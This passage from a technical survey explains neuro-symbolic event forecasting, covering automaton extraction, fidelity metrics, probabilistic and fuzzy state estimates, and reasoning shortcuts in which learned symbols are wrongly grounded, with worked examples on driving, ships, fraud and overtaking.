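Weiss and colleagues usually extracted automata with 10 or 11 states within 30 seconds from networks trained on random ten-state automata. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences, even at a length of 1,000 letters. Extraction worked less well on a network that recognised simple email addresses. After 400 seconds it had produced no usable automaton, and one attempt with 134 states did little better than chance on the training strings. The search did expose faults that the test set had missed. The network had classified all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the search revealed that it accepted "25.net" as an address.

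Hagedorn and colleagues extend L* to guards with numeric limits, such as a temperature above 13 degrees, and prove that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the size of the target. Their proof assumes a teacher that can determine with certainty whether a proposed automaton is correct. Weiss and colleagues could only approximate this check for a neural network.

Other researchers change the network to make extraction easier. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) pushes a recurrent network to move among a limited set of states. DeepDFA (2024) goes further by directly training a soft version of an automaton, whose transitions then become definite. The automaton is itself the trained model, so its predictions can't differ from those of a separate network.

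### What a high fidelity score can hide

The fidelity of an extracted rule is the share of inputs on which the rule and the network give the same output. Accuracy instead compares the rule's output with the correct answer. When a network wrongly accepts the string "25.net", an automaton that also accepts it has higher fidelity and lower accuracy than one that rejects it, and it explains that network better. Fidelity is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a rule can match all of the network's outputs but compute them differently.

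Fidelity depends on which inputs the researchers choose. The choice matters most when the event is rare, for example when a network warns about only 100 of the 10,000 sequences it reads.

| | Network warns | Network stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule warns | 40 | 10 |
| Rule stays silent | 60 | 9,890 |

The rule agrees with the network on 9,930 of 10,000 sequences, a fidelity of 99.3%. But it reproduces only 40 of the network's 100 warnings, and an operator will want only the warnings explained. Fidelity is high because warnings are rare, so even a rule that never issued one would have a fidelity of 99.0%.

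Weiss and colleagues had a similar problem with networks that check whether brackets in a string are balanced. When they looked for disagreements between network and automaton by sampling random strings, they extracted automata that could follow brackets only two or three levels deep, because random strings seldom contain deeper nesting. The targeted search produced automata that could follow eight levels. On the training strings, which included deep nesting, the automata from random sampling agreed with the two networks 87% and 94% of the time, and those from the targeted search agreed 99.98% of the time.

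Designers should therefore report fidelity separately for the cases where the network warns, along with the fraction of the rule's warnings that the network also gives. They should also search for disagreements near the decision boundary, for instance by changing one symbol at a time in sequences that trigger a warning.

### Choosing among the routes

The scores below come from different tasks, so they do not rank the methods.

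| Route | Readability | Accuracy | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer set automata (Katzouris and Paliouras) | 3 states, 5 to 8 transitions with comparisons | F1 of 0.92 to 0.97 | One per sequence, plus existing symbols |
| STELLE (Ferfoglia and colleagues) | 4 to 9 symbols for a correct prediction, 9 to 102 for a class | 64% on average over ten datasets | One per series |
| XLOG (Dubrovin and colleagues) | Two short rules for meetings | F1 of 0.83 with learned "close"; 0 on new scenes with hand-set "close" | One per moment for the event, none for "close" |
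| Extraction (Weiss and colleagues) | 10 or 11 states at best, over 100 at worst | At least 99.8% agreement with the network in the easy cases | Two example strings, once the network is trained |

If a forecaster's rule is meant to be the explanation, learning the automaton directly has the clear advantage that the learned rule makes the decision itself, so there is no second model whose fidelity needs checking. Extraction seems more useful for auditing a network that an organisation already relies on, where even a failed attempt can reveal mistakes.

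XLOG's approach is attractive because it doesn't need symbol labels, which are expensive. It still needs event labels, though, and a dataset can contain far fewer examples of an event than its number of labelled frames suggests. After Dubrovin and colleagues removed the duplicates from CAVIAR, its thousands of labelled frames contained only eleven observable starts of a meeting.

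## From a pattern to a probability and a time

A learned pattern defines the event to warn about, but the operator also needs to know how likely the event is and how soon it could happen. NeSyA, the system Manginas and colleagues built around the driver automaton, provides part of this information by turning the network's uncertainty about each symbol into a probability for each state of the automaton.

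### From symbol probabilities to state probabilities

NeSyA starts with the guards. The driver automaton stays in state 1 when the driver is not going fast and is also tired or facing a blocked road. Suppose the network's outputs for tired, blocked and fast are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. Three combinations of symbols satisfy the guard, and NeSyA adds up their probabilities:

```
tired, not blocked, not fast:   0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224
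not tired, blocked, not fast:   0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024
tired, blocked, not fast:       0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096
probability of the guard:                         0.344
```

Multiplying the values assumes the symbols are independent once the network has processed the image. If poor light makes the network misjudge both tiredness and blockage, the result will be inaccurate.

Listing combinations soon becomes impractical, since 20 symbols have more than a million of them. NeSyA therefore converts each guard into a compact circuit of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. The conversion can be slow, but NeSyA does it only once for each guard.

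The guard probabilities for one image form a transition matrix, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. In Manginas and colleagues' worked example, the outputs for a second image are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Current state | First image: to 0, 1, 2 | Second image: to 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14, 0.86, 0 | 0.03, 0.97, 0 |
| 1 | 0.056, 0.344, 0.6 | 0.021, 0.679, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

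Each row adds up to 1 because exactly one guard out of any state holds. The automaton certainly starts in state 0, so after the first image the state probabilities are 0.14, 0.86 and 0. For the second image, NeSyA multiplies each of these by the matching row of the second matrix and adds the results:

```
state 0:              0.14 × 0.03 + 0.86 × 0.021 = 0.022
state 1:              0.14 × 0.97 + 0.86 × 0.679 = 0.720
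state 2 (violation):  0.86 × 0.3                 = 0.258
```

There is therefore a 26% chance that a violation has already happened and a 72% chance that the next fast image will complete one. (One line of the paper misprints the middle value, 0.7197, as 0.7179.)

Both figures describe the present. A forecast also needs symbol probabilities for future images. Manginas and colleagues do not take this step, but one can extend their example by assuming that every later image gives the same outputs as the second. The probability of a violation then rises from 0.26 to 0.47 after one more image and 0.63 after two. With the same automaton, changing only the assumed chance that the next image shows a fast driver, from 30% to 10%, lowers the probability after one more image from 0.47 to 0.33.

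After ten more images, the calculated chance of a violation reaches 98%, although the network assigns speeding a probability of only 30% in each one. This is correct if each image is an independent 30% chance of speeding. But if the network assigns 30% each time because it can't clearly classify the same slow car, its errors are not independent and 98% is far too high. Operators should be wary of a probability that rises slowly during a long video in which nothing seems to change.

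### Learning what usually comes next

Alevizos and colleagues use past streams to estimate what will happen next, instead of assuming it. Their input is recorded data, such as a ship's speed, so they know for certain which symbols are true now.

The simplest method is to count how often the automaton moved from each state to each other state. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state. However, a stream can reach the same state in different ways, and the chain does not record which. A model could use the last several symbols instead, but with four possible symbols, the last seven can form 16,384 different histories.

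A prediction suffix tree uses a longer history only where that changes the prediction. Alevizos and colleagues illustrate this with the letters a and b. To apply their numbers to ships, suppose that every message is either slow or fast, and that the pattern is a sudden acceleration, defined as a slow message followed by a fast one.

| Latest messages | Chance that the next is slow | Chance that the next is fast |
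|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| slow, slow | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| fast, slow | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| fast | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The learning algorithm adds the history "fast, slow" because the chance of another slow message is 0.10 after that history, compared with 0.70 after "slow" alone. It also checks that the predicted symbol follows the longer history often enough to matter. After a fast message, earlier messages don't change the prediction, so the tree does not branch there.

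The system uses the tree to compute a waiting-time distribution, which is the chance that the pattern will first be complete after exactly one event, exactly two, and so on. After two slow messages, the chance is 0.25 for one event, 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 for two and 0.14 for three. If the automaton and the learned model form a single Markov chain, the general formula is:

```
chance of first completion after n events = s × N^(n−1) × (I − N) × 1
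```

Here, s marks the current state, N contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, I is the identity matrix, and the final 1 is a column of ones. The power of N accounts for the n − 1 events that leave the pattern unfinished, and the rest gives the chance that the next event completes it.

The combined chain becomes unwieldy at about 1,200 states on Alevizos and colleagues' computer. A second version of their system allows longer memories by following possible futures directly through the tree, and it can drop the least likely ones. It processes events at roughly half the speed.

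A waiting-time distribution adds up the probabilities of many futures that are each unlikely, so it can reveal a probable event that forecasting only the most likely next events would miss. For example, after two slow messages, the single most likely future is that the ship stays slow, but the chance that it suddenly accelerates within five messages is 76%.

The system also takes its forecast intervals from this distribution. In another example, the pattern is one a followed by three b's, and the stream has just produced the a. The shortest interval that reaches 50% confidence is 3 to 8 events ahead.

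These are counts of events, not minutes. A bank may prefer counts, since it wants to know whether the next few transactions will complete a fraud. Ships report their positions at irregular intervals, so Alevizos and colleagues interpolated the positions to one per minute, which makes the number of events equal the number of minutes.

### Being right and being early

A warning just before the event is easier to get right and less useful, so Alevizos and colleagues measure both accuracy and earliness. For intervals, they issue each forecast a fixed number of events before the complex event occurs and use a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses:

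```
interval score = width + 2 ÷ (1 − confidence) × size of the miss
```

Lower scores are better. If the interval is 3 to 8 and the event comes at 10, the score is 13 at 50% confidence and 45 at 90%, so overconfident mistakes raise the score most. The 2021 paper defines this score but omits the results for lack of space. *Wayeb* (Alevizos, Artikis and Paliouras, 2018) had already tested interval forecasts of when ships would enter the French port of Brest or fishing vessels would start to fish, measuring the precision and width of the intervals.

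The 2021 results test only whether the system can predict if the event will occur within a set number of future events. The system answers yes or no even when no event is coming, so the test also counts false alarms. Alevizos and colleagues summarise performance with a score on which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. They measure how early a forecast is by the smallest number of transitions still needed, as a share of the largest such number for any state. In the driver automaton, state 1 is at 50% and state 0 is at 100%.

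Alevizos and colleagues first tested forecasting on a million synthetic transactions from 100 credit cards. The pattern was eight transactions in a row with rising amounts. In the planted frauds, each amount was at least 100 units higher than the last. Legitimate sequences could rise by any amount and broke off at random before the eighth transaction. Trees with a memory of seven gave the best forecasts, while models that store every possible history could not go beyond three. A longer memory helped less when the forecast had to come earlier. The data were designed to contain long dependencies, so the test shows that the trees can find them, but not how common they are in real fraud.

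The second test used real ship positions around Brest. The pattern was at least two positions outside a 5-kilometre circle around the port, followed by one inside it. The ship with the most matches entered the port 368 times in about 30,000 positions. Models with longer memories again did better, but only in states more than halfway to completion. In earlier states, every model scored about 0.5. A single model for nine ships did almost as well as the model for this ship alone.

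The result for distant states is not as bad as it sounds. In the automaton, any ship with two successive positions outside the circle is one step from completion, whether it is 6 kilometres away or 600. Ships in states further from completion are still in port or left within the last minute or so, and it is hardly surprising that no model could predict their return. This measure of earliness is therefore a poor guide to how many minutes of warning a port would get, which is what its traffic managers need to know.

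### Fuzzy values instead of probabilities

*Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well a sequence satisfies a rule, without building an automaton. It uses fuzzy logic, in which every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and compares three ways of calculating "and" and "or". The last three columns below apply these definitions to the driver warning, again with the second image's outputs repeated.

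| Version | "A and B" | "A or B" | 2 images | 3 images | 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller value | the larger value | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Łukasiewicz | A + B − 1, at least 0 | A + B, at most 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Product | A × B | A + B − A × B | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Only the product version matches NeSyA's probabilities, and it matches them because this formula uses each of the network's outputs just once. When a formula repeats a symbol, the product version can give a value that differs from the true probability. If "tired" is 0.8, it gives "tired or not tired" a value of 0.84, although the statement is certain to be true. An operator who sees "violation: 0.60" therefore needs to know which logic produced the number to tell whether it is a probability.

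The choice of version also affects learning. Andreoni and colleagues trained image classifiers using only labels for whole sequences. For the most complex rules, which involved eight classes of image, the product version judged 96% of the sequences correctly, compared with 86% for Gödel and 88% for Łukasiewicz. Under the Gödel version, training corrects the classifier on only one image in each sequence, so learning depends heavily on which image that is.

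Skipping the automaton makes training much faster. With eight classes and sequences of 200 images, the logic took 1.6 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 33 seconds for NeSyA, and was slightly more accurate (94.7% against 92.9%). However, its calculation works backwards from the last image, which suits finished sequences. NeSyA's state probabilities seem more useful for a live forecast, because the system can update them with each new image and project forward from them.

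Andreoni and colleagues' results also weaken an earlier argument for probabilities. Manginas and colleagues compared NeSyA with FuzzyA, a fuzzy system that also uses automata. On their most complex pattern, with 30 images per sequence, NeSyA was 97% accurate and FuzzyA 50%. Andreoni and colleagues used a version of FuzzyA with a different training objective and rescaled state values. It performed about as well as NeSyA on short sequences but fell behind on long ones with a complex rule. Most of the improvement came from the new objective, so much of NeSyA's original lead was probably due to how FuzzyA was trained.

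### Accuracy against neural networks

Manginas and colleagues compared NeSyA with purely neural models on CAVIAR, a set of surveillance videos in which people meet or walk together. Every model received image crops of two people and a flag for whether they were close together. NeSyA's network had to recognise what each person was doing, such as walking or standing inactive, and a three-state automaton turned this into a label for each frame. The purely neural models replaced the automaton with a transformer or an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences. The table gives each model's F1 score, averaged over ten runs, at the learning rate that gave its best test score.

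| Model | Parameters | F1 in training | F1 in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyA | 0.26 million | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.20 |
| Transformer | 2.66 million | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.14 |
| LSTM | 0.40 million | 0.70 ± 0.23 | 0.56 ± 0.21 |

The experiment used only eight training sequences and three test sequences. NeSyA's lead of 0.07 over the transformer is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, and Manginas and colleagues advise caution. Choosing the learning rate by test score also makes every model look better than it would on new videos.

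The labels are a more serious problem. The human annotations did not always match the automaton on when an event started or ended, so Manginas and colleagues generated the labels by running the automaton on the annotated activities. NeSyA was therefore given the exact rule that produced the labels, while the other models had to infer it from eight sequences. The experiment suggests that a correct rule helps when data are scarce, but it cannot show whether the rule matches what people would call a meeting.

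Andreoni and colleagues gave their rule-based systems the same advantage. They generated 1,000 sequences of images for each task, used 800 for training and labelled them with the rule. The neural rivals replaced the rule with a transformer or a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. These are the shares of handwritten-digit sequences that each model classified correctly:

| Task | Fuzzy logic (product) | NeSyA | Transformer | GRU |
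|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, 2 to 10 images | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 classes, 2 to 10 images | 96.7% | 95.5% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 8 classes, 200 images | 94.7% | 92.9% | 53.0% | 56.4% |

The neural models learned the simplest rule without help but did little better than guessing on the hardest task. More training data might narrow the gap, but Andreoni and colleagues did not test this.

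In both studies, the models evaluated images they had already received. Alevizos and colleagues did test forecasts of complex events, but compared their system only with other statistical methods. None of these experiments shows whether a pattern-based forecaster predicts a future event better than a neural network trained directly to predict it.

### Rules that constrain a neural forecaster

Some forecasters use rules only during training. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) predicts the remaining steps of a business process, such as handling an order. Its neural network predicts one step at a time, adding each to the sequence, until it predicts the end. Training rewards the network for matching past cases and for obeying known rules, for example that one activity must eventually follow another.

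Two methods encourage the network to obey the rules. The local method gives the network feedback at every step. It works on rules with a failing state, such as state 2 of the driver automaton, where no later step can repair the violation. The global method works for any rule but is slower, because it generates complete continuations and estimates how many of them obey the rule. On three real datasets, adding the rules brought the predictions closer to what happened and made them obey the rules much more often.

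The rule only weakly explains such a forecast. It influenced the network's training, but the network doesn't use it to compute predictions, and those predictions can still violate it. The method could also backfire if the forecast is meant to warn that the rule will be broken. A network trained with the rule that every order gets a final check will tend to predict the check even when staff are about to skip it.

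### Which parts of a forecast the pattern explains

In a pattern-based forecast, the pattern determines what counts as the event, which steps are still missing, and the shortest possible wait. In the forecast that one a followed by three b's will be complete in 3 to 8 events, the pattern sets the minimum of 3 because three b's are still missing. The maximum of 8 comes from how often b's have followed one another in the past.

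The pattern does not explain how likely the missing steps are. When two ships have each just sent a slow message, the automaton is in the same state for both, and a fast message would complete the acceleration for either. But if the message before that was slow for the first ship and fast for the second, the tree gives the first a 25% chance of completion at the next message and the second a 90% chance. An operator who sees only the pattern and its current state gets the same explanation for both forecasts.

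When the symbols come from a neural network, the present state is a third source of uncertainty. The 0.47 in the extended driver example combines a 26% chance that the violation has already happened with a 21-point contribution from what the next image may show. An operator might stop the vehicle to prevent a future violation but can only investigate one that may already have happened, so the combined figure alone leaves out information that affects what to do.

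The statistical model can also use conditions that are not in the pattern. In the credit card test, the pattern required only that each amount be higher than the last, and forecasts based on that condition alone were poor. Alevizos and colleagues gave the model a second condition, whether the amount had risen by more than 100 units. For ships, they added distance from the port and, in one experiment, whether the ship was heading towards it. The pattern itself does not change, so a bank analyst who reads it as the reason for a warning would learn that the amounts kept rising, but not that the size of the rises had made fraud likely.

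## When a symbol does not mean what its name says

NeSyA's state probabilities are only as meaningful as the symbols behind them, and training does not always get the symbols right. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding that still gives the right final answer, so training does not correct it. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, define it with two conditions:

```
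fit(network) = best fit that any network could reach with this rule
P(symbols | image) ≠ true P(symbols | image)
```

The fit is the average log-probability that the system assigns to the correct final labels. A shortcut already has the best possible fit, so further training on the same labels does not favor replacing it.

### The swap in the driver automaton

Swapping "tired" and "blocked" is a reasoning shortcut in the driver automaton, because the guards use these symbols only in the combination "tired or blocked" and its opposite. If the network gives them probabilities t and b, then:

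```
P(tired or blocked) = 1 − (1 − t) × (1 − b)
```

Swapping t and b does not change this value, so the training error stays the same no matter how many sequences the network sees. But an operator who reads "tired" when the road is blocked may call the driver in for a rest while other vehicles head for the obstruction.

The swap is only one of many wrong groundings. Labels for two-image sequences determine what "fast" means and when "tired or blocked" holds, but not whether the driver is tired, the road is blocked, or both. For each of these three situations, the network may output any of the three. That gives 27 possible groundings, 26 of them wrong, even if the network treats fast and slow vehicles alike.

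In one of the 26, "tired" comes on for either problem and "blocked" never does. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to show why this matters even when the forecasts are right. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its network has learned to report "red light" for both, so the car stops whenever it should. Then the designers add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The network reports only a red light when a pedestrian is in the road, so in an emergency the car drives on. Readable rules are supposed to be easy to edit, but editing them is what makes this kind of shortcut dangerous.

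Manginas and colleagues report that, in their synthetic driving test, NeSyA correctly classified every test sequence for a pattern with three states and three symbols, the same size as the driver automaton. They do not report accuracy for the symbols themselves. A network that swapped "tired" and "blocked" would also have scored perfectly on the driver rule.

### A learned rule for overtaking

Boura and Katzouris checked the symbols as well as the event. They used dashcam videos from Oxford in which people had labelled each vehicle's action and location. The videos contain only 30 overtakes. Cutting these into clips of 6 to 10 frames, at most about a second long, gave 92 positive examples. About 2,000 negative clips show pairs of vehicles behaving as they often do before an overtake, but no overtake follows. The experiments left out overtakes involving the camera car.

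The four-state automaton that they learned from the human labels starts in state 1 and stays where it is if no guard holds.

| Current state | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both vehicles in the same lane, and vehicle 2 moving away | 4 (overtake) |
| 1 | otherwise, vehicle 2 moving towards the camera car | 2 |
| 2 | vehicle 1 stopped, and vehicle 2 in the incoming lane | 4 (overtake) |
| 2 | otherwise, vehicle 2 moving towards the camera car | 3 |
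| 3 | vehicle 1 in the incoming lane | 1 |
| 4 | always true | 4 |

The rule's F1 of 0.87 on the human labels is probably slightly inflated, because Boura and Katzouris aimed for the automaton that generalised best to the test clips.

Even with perfect symbols, the rule describes overtaking only loosely. Boura and Katzouris explain the first row by saying that the two vehicles are side by side and that one is stationary or slower than the other. The guard includes neither condition, so an operator given this explanation would read claims the system had not checked.

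### Right about the event, wrong about the symbols

Boura and Katzouris then replaced the human labels with two neural networks, one for actions and one for locations. They trained both networks through the automaton, using only a label for each whole clip. For comparison, they trained a version with an LSTM in place of the automaton.

On test clips, the four versions with the automaton had F1 scores from 0.31 to 0.55. The LSTM scored at most 0.15, and random guessing scores 0.13. The rule therefore helped a lot with so few examples, but the best result was still far below 0.87. Since the rule was the same, the shortfall must have come from the symbols.

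To find out, they deliberately overfitted a model until it recognised the training clips almost perfectly (F1 of 0.99), then compared its symbols with the human labels on those clips. The table also gives scores for detectors that they trained separately on symbol labels and tested on new clips.

| Symbol | Overfitted model, training clips | Separate detectors, test clips |
|---|---|---|
| Moving away | 0.301 | 0.328 |
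| Moving towards | 0.273 | 0.686 |
| Stopped | 0.301 | 0.573 |
| Other action | 0.000 | 0.158 |
| Vehicle lane | 0.000 | 0.504 |
| Incoming lane | 0.137 | 0.408 |
| Junction | 0.000 | 0.491 |
| Other location | 0.687 | 0.532 |

Some of the overfitted model's symbols did worse than a constant guess. The model scored 0.137 on "incoming lane", but a detector that always gave this answer would score 0.67, because it was the correct location in half of all cases.

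The automaton makes this easy because it signals an overtake after a single frame in which both vehicles are in the same lane and vehicle 2 is moving away. A network that recognises an overtake some other way, or has memorised the clip, can output those two symbols and be right. The symbols then encode the answer, which is an extreme form of leakage, and an explanation that cites them is circular. In preliminary experiments, Boura and Katzouris started from detectors that could already recognise the symbols, and training through the automaton still led to a shortcut.

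The obvious alternative is to train the detectors separately and leave them alone afterwards. When Boura and Katzouris attached the automaton to the separate detectors in the table, the F1 for overtaking was 0.00. They then supplied some of the correct labels by hand:

| Correct labels supplied | F1 for overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Locations of both vehicles | 0.01 |
| Actions of both vehicles | 0.43 |
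| Action of vehicle 1 and location of vehicle 2 | 0.81 |
| All four | 0.87 |

Correcting the two symbol types in the guard from state 2 to state 4 brings the score to 0.81. One of them, the action of vehicle 1, appears nowhere else in the rule. Locations appear in three guards, yet correcting them alone barely improved the score. Designers who can get only a few labels should therefore test which symbols affect the score most, because how often a symbol appears in the rule is a poor guide to its effect.

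With separate training, the symbols bore some relation to their names, but the system never recognised an overtake correctly. Training through the rule produced a system that recognised some overtakes, but nothing in that training required the symbols to match their names. A buyer who looked only at the event score would choose the second system, even though its symbols could be misleading as an explanation.

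The dataset is too small to show how common the problem is. The test sets contained between 17 and 46 positive clips, many of them cut from the same few overtakes. The symbol scores of 0.000 to 0.687 come from one split of the data and a model that was overfitted on purpose. They prove that a network can satisfy this rule with wrong symbols, but they do not show how far the model that scored 0.55 did so. A small dataset also makes memorising easy, so more videos might remove part of the problem, but they would not fix the swap in the driver automaton.

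More data would help the detectors. When trained on a random 60% of the whole annotated dataset, they scored between 0.715 and 0.980, although a random split may put very similar moments from one video in both training and testing. Boura and Katzouris did not attach the automaton to these stronger detectors. Doing so would have been the most useful next experiment, because it would show whether the system can recognize events well using symbols that mean what their names say.

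### When labels are enough to fix the symbols

According to Marconato and colleagues, whether shortcuts are possible depends on the rule, the situations the training data cover, the mappings the network can learn, and the training objective.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turn this into an exact condition. They assume that the network already sorts images correctly into groups, so that images get the same symbol if and only if they show the same thing. The only open question is which name belongs to which group. Each labelled example rules out some ways of assigning the names. If only one assignment survives, the system can learn the right symbols, and the number of examples it needs grows slowly as the permitted error ε shrinks:

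```
examples needed > (1/κ) × log(B/ε)
```

Here B is a constant for the task, and κ depends on how the data are distributed. If several assignments remain possible, no amount of data is enough to identify the correct one. The expected error is then at most d/L, where L is the number of names and d is the number of groups on which the remaining assignments disagree.

Leaving speed aside, the groups for the driver rule are "neither", "only tired", "only blocked" and "both". The labels identify "neither", but the other three names can be assigned to the other three groups in any order. Correct grouping therefore reduces the 27 groundings to six, but five of those are still wrong. Because three of the four groups can be misnamed, the bound on the error is 75%.

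He and Li also prove that correct grouping is not guaranteed. If more than one combination of symbols is compatible with the same final answer, a sufficiently flexible network can always fit the labels with wrong symbols. Nearly every useful rule meets this condition, including the overtaking rule, which has two ways into state 4.

### Counting shortcuts before training

A designer can look for shortcuts without training anything. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a solver the rule, forbid the intended assignment of names, and ask it for any other assignment that satisfies the rule. If the solver finds none, there is no shortcut of the kind it searched for.

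A quicker test is to swap each pair of names and check whether the rule still holds. Takemura and colleagues prove that every such swap breaks a rule without shortcuts, but that a rule with shortcuts can also break under every swap. Consider a light that cycles through red, green and amber, with a rule that states only this order. Swapping any two names breaks the order. But calling red "green", green "amber" and amber "red" preserves it, even though all three names are wrong.

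Takemura and colleagues searched eight benchmark tasks, each in about half a second or less. Four tasks with handwritten digits had between 1 and 35 shortcuts, and at most one if every name had to be used exactly once. Two driving tasks with 21 symbols each had at least 10,000, at which point the search stopped. The driving figures overstate the danger somewhat, because the team described each of these tasks with only a handful of made-up examples, and a full training set would rule out more assignments.

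The repair method fixes one network output to its correct name, searches again, and repeats until no shortcut is left. The digit tasks needed one or two corrections. One of the driving tasks needed 21, which means checking every symbol. The method failed to finish on two other tasks, which have 8 and 21 outputs. This is odd, because once every output has its correct name, no other assignment can remain. The failures may be due more to the software than to the tasks.

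Deciding whether a rule has shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large rule. This hardly matters for a pattern as small as the driver automaton. A designer would have to write out the automaton's constraints on labelled sequences, but could then learn before training that "tired" and "blocked" are interchangeable.

### Adding rules and examples

If the labels allow several readings, one remedy is to add examples that rule out the wrong ones. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) tests this with images of the digits 0 to 4. The network received pairs of images labelled with their sum, at first only for 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums determine how it must read 0 and 1, but it can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get the totals of 5 and 6 right.

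Their system writes the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for a possible fact, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", or for its negation. When a rule fails, the error passes back directly to the facts involved. The table gives the percentage of digits that this system recognised. It also includes two versions of NeurASP, an older system that combines a network with an answer set program, and DeepProbLog, which, like NeSyA, adds up the probabilities of all symbol combinations that satisfy a rule.

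| Sums added | Matrix system | NeurASP, every case written out | NeurASP, compact rule | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.2 |
| All three | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 0.2 |

About 41% of the standard test images for these digits are 0s and 1s, so a network that relies entirely on the shortcut, getting every 0 and 1 right and every other digit wrong, would score 41.1%.

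Adding the sum 0 + 2 in theory leaves only the correct reading, because it determines 2, and the sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 then determine 3 and 4. But the matrix system reached 68.3%, and the compact version of NeurASP stayed at 41.1%, while the version with every case written out reached 97.4%. So training may not find the right symbols even when they are the only solution, and two ways of writing the same rule can give very different symbols.

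Takemura and Inoue's results do not support their conclusion that systems like DeepProbLog struggle to escape shortcuts. Any network that satisfied 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 would score at least 41%, so a network at 0.2% has failed to learn the task at all. Although the experiment is good evidence that extra examples help, it is a weak basis for judging which design is safest.

They also studied rules that a network can satisfy by never triggering them. In this test, the training labels never included the digit 6. Instead, there was a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network trained with semantic loss, a penalty for breaking rules, never broke this rule because it never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, and it recognised none of the 6s. The matrix system recognised 92.3% of them, but only 42.4% in a second collection of digits. The driver rule could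 fail in the same way if designers use it only as a penalty during training, because a network that never reports "fast" can never break it.

### One labelled example per symbol

A single labelled image of a tired driver on a clear road would be enough to tell the correct grounding from the swap, provided the network generalises from it. Andolfi and Giunchiglia designed their method for this situation. Their network turns each image into a point in space, and the average point of a symbol's labelled examples serves as its prototype. The probability of a symbol depends on the distance to its prototype:

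```
P(symbol) = exp(−distance²) ÷ sum of exp(−distance²) over all alternatives
```

Training through the rule still moves the points. But every symbol is now defined by closeness to an image that a person has labelled, so its meaning drifts less easily.

With prototypes and one labelled image per concept, the F1 for DeepProbLog's symbols rose from 4% to 96% on sums of handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on patterns of coloured shapes. Part of this gain comes from the labels alone. An ordinary network pretrained on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, reached 55% on the digits and 91% on the shapes, so prototypes added only three points for the shapes.

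Other remedies were less dependable on the digits. Labelling every 4 and every 9 in the data left DeepProbLog's symbols at 1%, and so did adding a training term that rewards using many different symbols. Combining the two raised the figure to 96%, but the same combination reached only 31% with semantic loss.

The method also needs a labelled example of every class. DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65% when one class of shape or colour had no labelled example, and to 42% when two had none.

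Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 real dashcam images for 21 symbols each, and the F1 rose from 8% to only 16%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. One example can represent all handwritten 4s because they look much alike, but tired drivers and blocked roads vary far more. The driving result is therefore probably the better guide to how much a few labels would help a forecaster that uses camera images.

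### Reporting doubt about the symbols

If labels are too expensive, the system could at least show users that the symbols' meanings are uncertain. Andolfi and Giunchiglia describe BEARS, a 2024 method, as an attempt to tell users when a model is using a shortcut and to help them choose what to label next.

This is hard for a system like NeSyA because it assumes that the symbols are independent. Takemura and colleagues cite 2025 work by van Krieken and others showing that this assumption prevents a model from expressing such doubt correctly. For the driver rule, suppose an image shows a tired driver on a clear road, and the training labels cannot settle whether the right word is "tired" or "blocked". The correct answer would give a 50% chance to "only tired", a 50% chance to "only blocked", and no chance to "neither", so the condition "tired or blocked" would be certain.

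But NeSyA's network can only give one probability per symbol. If it gives "tired" and "blocked" 0.5 each, multiplying puts 25% on "neither", so "tired or blocked" gets only 0.75. The labels require a value of 1, so training pushes the probability of one symbol toward 1, even though the network had no evidence for choosing it over the other.

Using several networks together can avoid this. Marconato and colleagues include such ensembles among the methods for making a system's confidence reflect its shortcuts. If half the networks have learned the right grounding and half the swap, averaging their answers for whole combinations could let the display correctly show the operator that one of the two problems is almost certainly present, but not which. This works only if the networks disagree, because if they all learn the same wrong grounding, their agreement will look like confirmation.

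An even simpler option for the driver automaton is to display "tired or blocked" as a single symbol. This makes the explanation less specific, but it removes a distinction that the model could not have learned from the training labels.

### Small changes to the image

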